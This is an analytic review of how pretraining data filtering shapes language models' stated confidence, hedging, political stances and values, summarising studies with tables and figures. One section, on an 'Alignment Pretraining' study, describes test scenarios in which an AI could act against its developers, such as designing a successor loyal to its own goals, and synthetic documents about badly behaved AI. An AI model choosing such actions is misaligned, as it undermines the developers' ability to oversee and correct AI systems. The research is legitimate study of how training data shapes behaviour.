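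There is less evidence about votes. Pezzuti, Leonhardt and Warren (2021), in *Certainty in Language Increases Consumer Engagement on Social Media*, found that brands' posts on Facebook and Twitter got more likes, comments and shares when they included words such as "always" and "forever". In two controlled experiments, they found that expressing certainty increased engagement by making the brand seem more powerful. This is weak evidence about Reddit, where readers may resent a stranger who sounds too sure. If certainty wins votes there, a vote threshold would favour assertive posts whether or not they were right. Quality classifiers may not distinguish accurate text from inaccurate text either, since the copy of GPT-3's filter gave reliable and unreliable news similar scores.

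### What "I'm certain" does to a model's answers

Zhou and colleagues also tested how these phrases in a prompt affect a model's answers. They added 50 phrases to quiz questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think it's", and let GPT-3 finish the answer. Across four sets of questions, GPT-3 answered correctly 47% of the time after phrases expressing doubt and 40% after phrases expressing certainty. On one set of trivia questions, accuracy was 42% after "I'm certain it's", 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's", and 63% with no added phrase.

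Accuracy was especially low with phrases that presuppose the answer is true, such as "We realize it's", and these phrases account for much of the gap. The effect was smaller in GPT-4, which scored 82% on the trivia questions with hedges and 79% with boosters.

The researchers suggest that the models were imitating how people use these phrases online. On Stack Exchange, "I'm sure" often comes from someone who doesn't know the answer. The results for prompts with percentages fit this explanation. Accuracy usually peaked when the prompt expressed 70 to 90% certainty, and it fell at 100%. In a sample of 100 uses of "100%" from the Pile, 44 included a negation, as in "not always 100% reliable", and only 3 expressed complete certainty.

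The match between the corpus and the models' behaviour is striking, but nobody retrained a model on different text to confirm the link. If the explanation is right, a filter could change what a model associates with "I'm sure" as well as how often it writes the phrase.

In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026), Xia, Schoenegger and Roth looked for the training texts that influence a model's stated confidence. They asked post-trained Olmo and Llama models to answer a question and give the probability that the answer was right. For each response, they retrieved training texts that resembled the question and answer, and others that resembled the wording about confidence. They then estimated which texts had more influence by comparing how training on each text would change the model with how training on the response would change it.

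The texts about confidence had more influence in 56% of comparisons for the 13-billion-parameter version of Olmo 2, and in only 41% for the 7-billion-parameter version. This suggests that some models learn to talk about confidence partly from text unrelated to the question. But the results differ between the two versions, and such estimates can poorly predict the effect of removing the texts and retraining the model.

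### FineWeb-Edu and RefinedWeb compared

In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a filter's effect on confidence. They trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on mixtures containing FineWeb-Edu, DCLM or RefinedWeb (a web corpus with little quality filtering). They measured each model's accuracy and confidence on 20 multiple-choice benchmarks, defining confidence as the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer, averaged over each benchmark.

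Their measure of "alignment" has nothing to do with values. It is the correlation between accuracy and confidence across a group of benchmarks:

r_align = corr(accuracy, confidence)

Alignment is high if a model is more confident on the benchmarks where it is more accurate. But a model can have high alignment and poor calibration. If its accuracy on three benchmarks is 40%, 50% and 60% and its confidence is 97%, 98% and 99%, the correlation between the two is 1, even though the model is badly overconfident on all three.

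The table shows how the base models' results changed when the mixture contained FineWeb-Edu instead of RefinedWeb.

| Benchmarks | Accuracy, 240M (points) | Alignment, 240M | Accuracy, 1B (points) | Alignment, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | −0.9 | −0.15 | −0.7 | −0.04 |
| Science | +2.1 | −0.14 | +2.5 | −0.03 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | +5.0 | −0.80 | −4.4 | +0.16 |
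| Meaning, such as recognising paraphrases | +1.0 | +0.13 | −1.3 | −0.06 |

In the small models, FineWeb-Edu (third row) improved accuracy but reduced alignment from 0.68 to −0.12. In the larger models, it reduced accuracy and slightly improved alignment. Fan and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on small models to choose a filter for large ones.

That advice seems sensible, but the alignment figures for this group come from only four benchmarks, one of which has just 56 questions, and a correlation across four points can change a lot by chance. The FineWeb-Edu and RefinedWeb mixtures also contained different code. The DCLM mixtures used the same code as the FineWeb-Edu ones, so they are a better comparison in that respect. Alignment for the DCLM mixtures was 0.54 in the small models and 0.01 in the larger ones, so the gap with FineWeb-Edu again appeared mainly at the smaller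 size.

The study measured probabilities on multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show whether any of the models sounded more certain. No published ablation seems to have counted hedges in the output of models trained with and without a filter. Several teams have trained suitable models but tested them only on benchmarks. Myntti and colleagues trained models on separate registers, and *SmolLM2* (2025) describes models trained on 350 billion tokens each of FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. The SmolLM2 team calls DCLM's text more conversational, so the model trained on it might hedge differently.

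Counting hedges in such models' writing would take little effort. About 6,000 sentences from each model would usually be enough to detect a fall in hedged sentences from 20% to 18%, if the sentences were independent. Researchers would also need several training runs per corpus to rule out chance differences between runs.

### Preference training as a rival explanation

Even if filtering makes base models hedge less, it may not be the main reason that assistants sound sure. In their 2024 study, Zhou and colleagues also gave MMLU questions to nine models, including versions of GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude. The models rarely used hedges or boosters unless prompted to show their certainty. Across all prompts for reasoning or certainty, 20% of answers had boosters and 14% had hedges. Only 53% of the answers with boosters were right.

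The researchers then compared models from different stages of training. Base models and a GPT-3 model tuned on example answers used more hedges than boosters. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that a preference model scores highly, used more boosters than hedges.

One open reward model gave plain answers about capital cities an average score of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for answers with boosters (words that express certainty) and −1.86 for answers with hedges (words that express doubt). The human choices it had learned from showed a much weaker bias against hedges, which appeared in 4.47% of the texts that people chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% compared with 2.72%), so people's choices did not favour emphatic certainty. Marking down a hedge is reasonable when the question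 has a simple factual answer and the response gets it right.

This is good evidence that preference training changes how models hedge. The GPT-3 base model had learned from text chosen by GPT-3's quality classifier and still preferred hedges to boosters. The filter therefore didn't make the model avoid expressing doubt, though it may have reduced hedging compared with an unfiltered model.

Post-training often damages calibration too. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions on MMLU. They sorted the models' answer probabilities into ten bands and calculated the expected calibration error:

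ECE = Σ (share of cases in band) × |accuracy in band − average confidence in band|

The average error rose from 0.06 in the base models to 0.19 after post-training, even though accuracy improved by 3.7 percentage points. Presenting the questions in chat format increased the error to 0.22. The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer came from the user, by 16 to 27 points on average, depending on how the researchers measured confidence.

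*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found that models became more confident after instruction tuning, but their calibration didn't change uniformly. Post-training also doesn't erase everything a base model has learned about its own confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a direction in base models' internal activations that corresponds to confidence. Adding it to the post-trained versions changed the confidence they stated in all three model families tested. Filtering could therefore still affect an assistant's internal confidence, even if post-training determines most of what the assistant says about it.

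### How recent models express doubt

In newer models, whether a model hedges seems to be a better sign of its confidence than which hedge it uses. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They told the models to use a hedge when uncertain. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they sampled more answers to the same question and calculated the share that didn't contradict the sentence. For each hedge, they then averaged this share over all the sentences containing it.

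The averages for different hedges were close together, and the same hedge often went with different levels of confidence on different tasks. For one Qwen3 model, the ranking of hedges had a correlation of only 0.27 across tasks. The correlation was 0.88 when the researchers also counted "no hedge" as a marker. The model could largely separate doubtful answers from the rest, but its choice between hedges such as "perhaps" and "probably" carried little reliable information.

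Recent models don't necessarily hedge too little. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 essays by human experts, 75 by other people and 75 by four language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The study separates "genuine" markers of uncertainty, such as "may" or "some studies suggest", from "performed hesitancy", which covers vague remarks about how complex a subject is.

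| Markers per 100 sentences | Experts | Other people | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 28.3 | 18.2 | 24.2 |
| Performed hesitancy | 5.7 | 5.8 | 11.4 |

The models used fewer genuine markers of uncertainty than the experts but about twice as much performed hesitancy, so the total number of hedges was similar. Counting all hedges together would have hidden this main difference between the experts' essays and the models'. The prompts asked the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, which probably increased the number of genuine markers. A language model labelled the hedges, without a formal check against human readers.

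## Values and political stance

A filter can change which topics a corpus covers, which positions its documents take and whose writing it contains. A change in one of these does not necessarily change the others, or the positions expressed in the output of a model trained on the corpus.

A filter that selects only by topic doesn't change the mix of opinions on each topic, just as it doesn't change the tone. If such a filter halves the share of text about immigration, a model trained on the filtered data should bring up immigration less often, but it will still have learned from the same mix of opinions about it.

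Suppose rural and urban writers each wrote half of the pages about immigration in a pretraining pool, and 80% of the rural pages and 40% of the urban ones support tighter limits. A filter that keeps rural pages half as often as urban ones lowers the overall share supporting tighter limits from 60% to 53%. A filter that keeps both groups' pages at the same rate could still lower that share to 40% if it mostly kept rural writers who sound and think like urban ones.

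*Data Caricatures* (2025) tested 16 quality filters and found that most were more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American Language, especially in social media posts and song lyrics. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) found that filters for offensive text flag mentions of transgender people unusually often. Neither result shows which opinions the filters removed.

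A model's answers depend on more than its corpus. *Large Means Left* (2025) scored models on their agreement with political statements and found that larger models consistently scored further left than smaller ones. Translating the statements also changed the scores.

### Counting political documents

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured political positions in training data and in the models trained on it. They studied three open models with separate pretraining corpora: Olmo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia. They analyzed six datasets, using all of Olmo 3's preference data and random samples from the other five, excluding code and mathematics. After removing non-English text, they had about 474,000 documents from Dolma 3, 224,000 from the preference data and 145,000 to 194,000 from each of the other four.

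Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one model labelled a document neutral, the other model's label counted. If one labelled it left-leaning and the other right-leaning, Gemma's label counted. The instructions defined left and right in American terms, with "estate tax" as an example of left-leaning vocabulary and "death tax" as its right-leaning equivalent.

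| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of Olmo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Midtraining of Olmo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Instruction data | Supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
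| Preference data | DPO training of Olmo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset. The post-training data contains less political text than the pretraining data but is much more one-sided.

On 2,923 news articles that people had rated, the classifier recognised 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so it may understate the skew toward left-leaning documents. Mislabelling neutral documents as political could matter more, because nearly all the documents are neutral. If the classifier labelled just 1% of Dolma 3's neutral documents as right-leaning, those errors would make up over 40% of its right-leaning total.

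As a check, Ceron and colleagues looked at which news outlets the documents came from. Of the documents they could match to one of 94 popular American outlets, 80 to 86% came from left-leaning ones, depending on the corpus. This is weaker support than it seems, because 74 of the 94 outlets counted as left-leaning.

Left- and right-leaning documents also differed in subject. Both often discussed the federal government, climate and China, but minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing were prominent mainly in left-leaning documents, and taxation, Christianity and gun laws mainly in right-leaning ones. A filter that selects only by topic could therefore change the ratio of left- to right-leaning documents without changing the balance of opinion on any issue.

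### How closely models match their data

To compare data with models, the researchers turned to eight policy issues. Another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether each document supported or opposed a policy, and they calculated

stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

In RefinedWeb, for example, 2,044 documents supported a "liberal society", meaning civil rights and protection for minorities, and 641 opposed it, for a stance of 0.52. 705 documents supported strict law and order and 919 opposed it, for a stance of −0.13.

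The researchers tested the models on 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. They put each statement in six forms, combined each form with 12 instructions and sampled 30 answers to each combination, or 2,160 answers per statement. They then correlated each model's stances on the eight issues with those expressed in a dataset it had been trained on.

| Model | Dataset | Correlation | 95% interval |
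|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3, after supervised fine-tuning | Instruction data | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, after DPO | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, final version | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon2, base | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia, base | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

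The average is 0.88. Pythia's correlation isn't statistically significant, partly because many of its answers were unusable. Base models in general gave less consistent answers than post-trained ones.

The average correlation of 0.88 may not be strong evidence that models learn their politics from their corpora, because five of the seven pairs involve Olmo 3 and each correlation rests on only eight points. Ceron and colleagues describe the results as associations and don't claim that changing the data would change the models proportionally.

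The wording of the issues also inflates the correlation. Supporting the policy is the left-wing position on four issues and the right-wing position on the other four. A model that took the left-wing side of every issue with equal force would have stances that correlate at 0.91 with RefinedWeb's, higher than Falcon2's 0.88. The correlation therefore shows that the models and corpora lean the same way, but it provides little evidence that models reproduce how strongly their corpora lean on each issue.

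It also can't show that a model's stances came from its own corpus, because the stances in the four pretraining corpora are so similar, with an average correlation of 0.96. Given the published figures, the stances of Olmo 3's base model must have a correlation of at least 0.76 with those in RefinedWeb, which it wasn't trained on.

### Curation and the strength of opinions

The Pile and RefinedWeb are the least curated of the four pretraining corpora, and Dolma 3 and Dolmino 3 are the most curated. All four lean the same way on all eight issues, but not equally strongly. Each of the less curated corpora differs significantly from each of the more curated ones on foreign policy and economic policy. Ceron and colleagues conclude that curation keeps the direction of a corpus's stances but changes their strength on some issues.

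The correlations fit this conclusion: the two less curated corpora correlate at 0.997 with each other and the two more curated ones at 0.994, while correlations between the groups range from 0.93 to 0.96. But the corpora also contain different material from different years. The Pile includes books and scientific papers, and Dolma 3 has a large collection of academic PDFs. None of the comparisons used the same pool before and after filtering.

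The less curated corpora have 2.27 and 2.55 left-leaning documents per right-leaning one, and the more curated ones have 1.77 and 1.66, so if curation were the main cause of the differences, it would have made the corpora *less* left-leaning. But in the same study, the ratio was 2.75 in Olmo 2's main corpus and 3.12 in its midtraining data, even though much of Olmo 2's web text had passed DCLM's quality classifier. The choice of sources and topics could easily matter more than the strictness of the filter.

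### Training on partisan text

Showing that a corpus's politics can change a model's requires an experiment. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) describes an early one. The researchers continued the pretraining of two existing models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six corpora of similar size. Each corpus contained left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news outlets or Reddit. The researchers first removed hateful posts so that the corpora would differ in politics without containing open abuse.

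They then tested the models on the 62 statements of the Political Compass, an online quiz that gives separate social and economic scores from −10 to 10. The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. In the largest shift, RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03 after training on text from left-leaning Reddit communities.

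Most shifts were much smaller. RoBERTa's social score changed by an average of 1.60 points after training on Reddit text and 0.64 after training on news. Its economic score changed by 0.90 and 0.61, respectively. Training for longer or on more partisan text didn't push the model to the extremes. Feng and colleagues suspect that the original pretraining, on far more text, limited how far the models could shift. That limit wouldn't apply to a filter used from the start of pretraining.

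The changes also affected later tasks. After further training to detect misinformation, the models trained on left-leaning text were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with left-leaning ones, and the models trained on right-leaning text did the opposite.

This is causal evidence that political text can change a model's answers. But the models are tiny by current standards, and critics of the Political Compass object to its vague statements and unclear scoring. Left- and right-leaning Reddit communities also discuss different subjects in different styles, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of opinion. No known quality filter produces text as one-sided as these corpora. Left-leaning documents make up 64% of the political text in Dolma 3 and 72% in the Pile, a much smaller difference than the one between the Reddit corpora.

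### Removing and adding text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) provide more recent causal evidence about a different kind of value, namely how an AI system should behave when its interests conflict with those of its users or developers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, they tested whether models learn how to behave in such conflicts from what people write about AI. Unlike Feng's team, they trained their 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, on 500 billion tokens of DCLM followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining data.

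One model's corpus contained almost no text about AI. A blocklist removed any document that mentioned terms such as OpenAI, large language models or HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It also removed documents that combined a word such as "robot" with a negative one such as "kills" or "dangerous". The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data. The researchers repeated some of the remaining documents to keep the amount of text the same.

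The blocklist was designed to miss as little as possible, so it also removed harmless text. Technical terms such as "neural network" were among the most frequent triggers, and one flagged document was a podcast transcript that mainly advertised a networking course.

Other models trained on the full corpus plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the training text. These were invented research papers, news stories and fiction about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The systems behaved well in one version of the documents and badly in the other.

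The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The researchers based 2,671 scenarios on articles and podcasts, and wrote synthetic documents about similar situations. They based the other 1,503 on textbook chapters and wrote no documents for them.

All models then went through the same post-training, with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action. The prompt for the post-trained models began by describing the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

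| Training text | Base model, article scenarios | Base model, textbook scenarios | Post-trained, article scenarios | Post-trained, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Text about AI removed, well-behaved AI added | 4% | 4% | 7% | 6% |

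Removing text about AI made the base model choose the harmful action less often, and adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate far more. The reduction extended to the textbook scenarios, so the model hadn't just memorised answers to particular situations.

The effect of removal is less certain than it appears in the table. Guessing would produce the harmful action half the time, so the full-corpus model's 45% is close to guessing. That model was also the most likely to favour an answer because of its position in the list, which pulls the result towards 50%. Part of the 14-point gap could therefore reflect how well the models handled the questions rather than what they had learned about AI. Chance could also contribute, because the researchers trained only one model on each version of the data. The drop to 9% is probably too large to be explained by these factors.

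### What remained after post-training

Post-training reduced the gap between the full-corpus and filtered models from 14 points to 6 on the article scenarios. The gap depended on the prompt, at 4 points with no description of the assistant and 10 points when the only description was "You are an AI assistant". Adding documents about well-behaved AI gave a more stable advantage of 22 to 29 points across the prompts.

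The model trained on text about badly behaved AI unexpectedly ended up better than the full-corpus model. Similarly, adding 4chan text in the other experiment made later steering away from toxicity more effective. Timing mattered as well as content, because the benefit disappeared when the researchers added the documents only near the end of base training. Those models still chose the harmful action 42 to 43% of the time after the same post-training.

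Adding the documents about well-behaved AI only in the last 1% of base training worked nearly as well as including them throughout pretraining, and took a tenth as much synthetic text. With no description of the assistant, the post-trained model chose the harmful action 15% of the time when the documents were added late, compared with 13% when they were included throughout.

The researchers also tested other traits with a personality questionnaire covering narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness, and found that post-training removed most of the differences between the models. Later training on harmful medical, financial or sports advice made all the models behave badly on unrelated questions, and the choice of pretraining text did not consistently protect against this.

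### Why adding text did more than removing it

Tice and colleagues think the added documents worked better because many describe an AI system that considers a harmful action and decides against it. A model trained on them learns to recognize the temptation and how to respond, while a model trained on almost no text about AI has no examples of either.

The added text was also much better targeted. The researchers wrote an average of about 2,800 documents for each article scenario, all with the desired outcome. The blocklist removed a broad mixture, including criticism, fiction, software documentation and some examples of good behaviour. A fairer comparison would add or remove the same amount of equally relevant text.

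This comparison matters for quality filters because they can only remove or reweight text. If a filter discards most descriptions of some behaviour, both good and bad, the model may have no clear tendency, and a modest amount of post-training data could determine what it does.

### From deliberate changes to side effects

The experiments by Feng's and Tice's teams show that changing the opinions in a corpus can change a model, but not how much a quality filter changes a model's opinions as a side effect.

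One difference is that Tice's added documents, though a small share of the corpus, all pushed the same behaviour in the same direction, and the test measured that behaviour. A quality filter may remove 90% of a pool, but the balance of opinion hardly changes if the filter passes both sides of an argument at similar rates. If it passed right-leaning pages 80% as often as left-leaning ones, a ratio of 1.77 left-leaning documents per right-leaning one would rise to 2.21, increasing the left-leaning share of political text from 64% to 69%.

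Text about AI may also be a special case. The test prompts identified the model as an AI, so descriptions of how AI systems behave were directly relevant. An essay about taxes doesn't describe how the model should act, and a model can learn to summarise such an essay without adopting its opinion.

The "full" corpus in Tice's experiment was DCLM, which had already been through a strict quality filter, so the experiment tested the removal of one subject from filtered text. Giving the same scenarios to models trained on DCLM and to models trained on the pool DCLM came from would measure the filter's side effect directly.

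### Moral and cultural values

Values also include moral concerns, which one influential theory in psychology divides into five "foundations": care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found separate directions for all five in the internal representations of base models, so pretraining alone was enough for the models to distinguish them. Post-training then made care more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B and sanctity more distinct in Mistral 7B, but made all five less distinct in Qwen2.5 7B. However, a model can represent a moral concern clearly without favouring it.

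Questionnaires come closer to measuring what a model favours. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports that models tend to endorse concern for others, conformity and security, and to reject power and personal achievement. On questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, they generally favour self-expression over survival and tend towards Western liberal values.

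Such results provide little evidence about filters, because post-training can produce or change these preferences. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through post-training and found that supervised fine-tuning generally established a model's values and that later preference training rarely changed them. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that instruction tuning made a model's values less varied and shifted them in different directions for different models.

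*Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) asked an Olmo model to write about food and clothing in 110 cultures. The model named more items that it had learned to associate with a culture when that culture appeared often in its training data, and for some rare cultures it named none. If a filter made a culture rarer in the data, the model would probably write about it in more generic terms.

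Quality filtering doesn't have to reduce a model's cultural knowledge. Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) adapted the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers to over 100 languages in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*. They trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on the top 10% of documents and found that this did not lower scores on tests of regional and cultural knowledge. By contrast, *FineVision* (2025) cites research on image-and-text models in which keeping only English data reduced cultural understanding while raising scores on Western-centred tests.

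The two results are compatible. The multilingual filter kept the top 10% of text within each language, so each language's share of the corpus stayed the same, while the English-only filter removed every other language. Both studies measured models' cultural knowledge rather than their values. A model might accurately describe a non-Western culture's wedding customs and still recommend a Western wedding by default. No published study seems to have measured the moral values in a corpus before and after quality filtering.

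### Do filters cause the political skew?

The left-leaning skew that Ceron's team found could come from filtering, or it could already be present in the text that people publish and crawlers collect.

Some indirect evidence supports filtering as an explanation for models' political lean. Large newspapers are prominent in the Reddit-linked pages that OpenAI used as examples of good text, and several of these newspapers lean left. In Gururangan's study of GPT-3's classifier, school newspapers from Democratic-leaning counties scored higher. Reddit votes offer less support, since the most common values in highly upvoted comments were humour and relatability, neither of which is obviously political.

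Perplexity filters might also favour some parties' writing. In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, Lerner and Yvon (2026) measured how well ten language models predicted party manifestos and parliamentary speeches. In each of ten languages, they ranked five party families by how predictable their manifestos were, then averaged the ranks into a score from 0 to 4. Equal treatment would give every family a 2.

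| Party family | Range of scores across ten models |
|---|---|
| Social democratic | 3.0 to 3.3 |
| Conservative | 2.4 to 3.1 |
| Socialist and other left | 1.5 to 2.2 |
| Liberal | 1.5 to 2.0 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.4 to 0.8 |

Conservative manifestos were easier to predict than those of liberal parties or parties further left, so this isn't a simple preference for the left. Keeping only low-perplexity text might favour large, established parties over nationalist ones, while keeping text with middle or high perplexity could do the opposite.

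The differences are moderate. With texts of matched length, one Llama model encoded passages from the manifesto of Portugal's Socialist Party in an average of 128 bits and passages from the manifesto of the far-right party Chega in 152. Lerner and Yvon didn't filter any data, and their models were much larger than the one trained on Wikipedia that CCNet used, so the effect on a real corpus is unknown.

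The left-leaning skew seems more likely to come from published text than from quality filters. RefinedWeb had little quality filtering and still contains 2.27 left-leaning documents per right-leaning one, a higher ratio than in the heavily curated Dolma 3. Filters could have strengthened or weakened the skew in particular corpora, but it can arise without a quality classifier. However, RefinedWeb isn't raw text, because its developers removed pages by web address and by simple rules, and Common Crawl had already chosen which pages to collect.

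Researchers could get direct evidence by running Ceron's classifier on 200,000 documents from a pool and 200,000 from the same pool after filtering. Samples of this size would usually be enough to detect a change of about 10% in the ratio. At the speed reported in the study, labelling both samples would take only about four days on one GPU.

Evidence of skewed opinions before any quality filtering is clearer outside American politics. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identified 118 million articles from state-controlled media in the FineWeb corpora, which had basic cleaning but were not filtered by a quality classifier. These articles made up as much as 17.8% of the web data in one language, Uyghur.

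Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that models were more favourable to governments when answering in the languages of countries with less media freedom. Commercial models also gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English. The comparison between countries is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect from the composition of the web data.

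An unfiltered corpus is not necessarily neutral. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, filters Russian-language text by source and topic. It argues that Russian law suppresses dissent on subjects such as LGBT rights, so the pages that remain online reflect the state's position more than public opinion. The filter deliberately targets political content to counteract the state's earlier selection.

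## Whether the effects last through larger runs, post-training and retraining

A filter's effect on a base model's tone may never reach the assistants people use. Larger training runs could make filters unnecessary, and post-training could replace the base model's tone or values. But small effects could also grow, because people choose which model outputs to post online, and developers collect text from the web to train later models.

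### Larger training runs

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether filters still help when computing power is plentiful and text is scarce. They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from unfiltered Common Crawl text. They then trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on these samples, repeating the text many times. They compared the smallest sample with five filtered versions of it.

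| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words | 50.4% |
| Limits on repetition | 45.3% |
| English only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb's rules | 13% |
| DCLM's full pipeline | 2.1% |

Models with at least 330 million parameters, given enough training steps, reached a lower loss when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any of the filtered ones. At the smallest size, the unfiltered model showed no sign of ever overtaking the models trained with four of the five filters. The larger models' result is surprising because two of the three test sets, FineWeb-Edu and a collection of synthetic educational texts, contain the kind of prose that filters select, and training on the unfiltered sample eventually led to better predictions on those too.

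These conditions are far from current practice. DCLM's pipeline left only about 14 million tokens of the sample, compared with 3.8 trillion in the full DCLM corpus, so a large model soon runs out of new text. Models trained on unfiltered text also need more passes to overtake those trained on filtered text as the pool grows. A billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text overtook its RefinedWeb counterpart after about one pass through 670 million tokens, three through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate to DCLM's whole pool of 240 trillion tokens and estimate that training without a filter would work best at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is 2,000 times their figure for the largest existing runs and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030.

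Developers can reuse filtered text. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) found that training for up to ten passes on a heavily filtered dataset can beat one pass through the ten-times-larger dataset it was drawn from. This held across compute budgets spanning several orders of magnitude, provided the training recipe was adjusted. Changing how often individual documents appeared also improved results. Repeating the whole filtered dataset doesn't change its proportions, so its tone should affect the model just as much as in a single pass.

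### Why loss says little about default tone

Average loss barely registers a model's default tone. Suppose two models write encyclopedic prose equally well, but one expects it in 10% of documents and the other in 60%. On an encyclopedia article, the first model does worse only until the opening words reveal what kind of text it is. Its extra loss over the whole article is at most

ln(0.6 / 0.1) = 1.79

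Two models' losses on a 1,000-token article could differ by 0.0018 per token, about 0.05% of the best loss in the Bitter Lesson study (3.37). Yet with a neutral prompt, the second model would write encyclopedic prose six times as often as the first.

Mohri and colleagues saw something similar when they added documents with scrambled word order, totaling twice the size of their original sample. A model with 330 million parameters then predicted ordinary web pages better on average, but the advantage disappeared on the first token. Nothing before that token shows whether a page is scrambled, so the model has to rely on the proportions in its training data. They don't expect larger models to avoid this, and they consider it unimportant because most uses involve more than a few tokens. It could matter a lot for default tone, since a model tends to continue in the tone of its opening.

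They also suspect that models handle changes in the mix of documents well but handle changes in the text that follows a given context poorly. A filter that selects for tone within a topic makes the second kind of change. If developers stopped filtering, their models would take on the tone of the unfiltered data. This would end the filters' effect, but it wouldn't show that the effect had been small.

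### What post-training does to the default

Pretraining can affect how an assistant behaves by default, how it behaves under unusual prompts, or how easily further training changes it. Most studies measure only the default behaviour.

Post-training can change a model's default opinions very quickly, even when the creators of the training data didn't set out to teach opinions. *Value Drifts* tested models on 550 questions about 11 contested topics at successive points in training. When a small Llama 3 base model was fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38. Most of this change came within the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning the same base model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, left the probability of a neutral stance almost unchanged and raised the probability of a supportive one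 by 0.15. Among the documents related to the test questions, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

A filter that shifted a corpus's opinions by a few percentage points could easily have no detectable effect after post-training, especially since Olmo 3's instruction data is politically more one-sided than its pretraining data. Effects on tone are probably even easier to erase. *Value Drifts* examined two preference datasets in which the preferred and rejected answers mostly took similar stances but differed in length, tone and style. Preference training therefore gave the models little information about values compared with how to write.

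In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured the influence of pretraining on reward models, which score answers during post-training. They built one reward model from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and another from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference data for both. Then they had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

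The reward model built from Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", higher, while the one built from Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The pretrained base models already showed the same preferences. The gap narrowed during the first third of training on 77,000 preference pairs but did not close after that. About 100,000 pairs from another dataset removed most of the gap, but reward models built from Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma ones after that many pairs.

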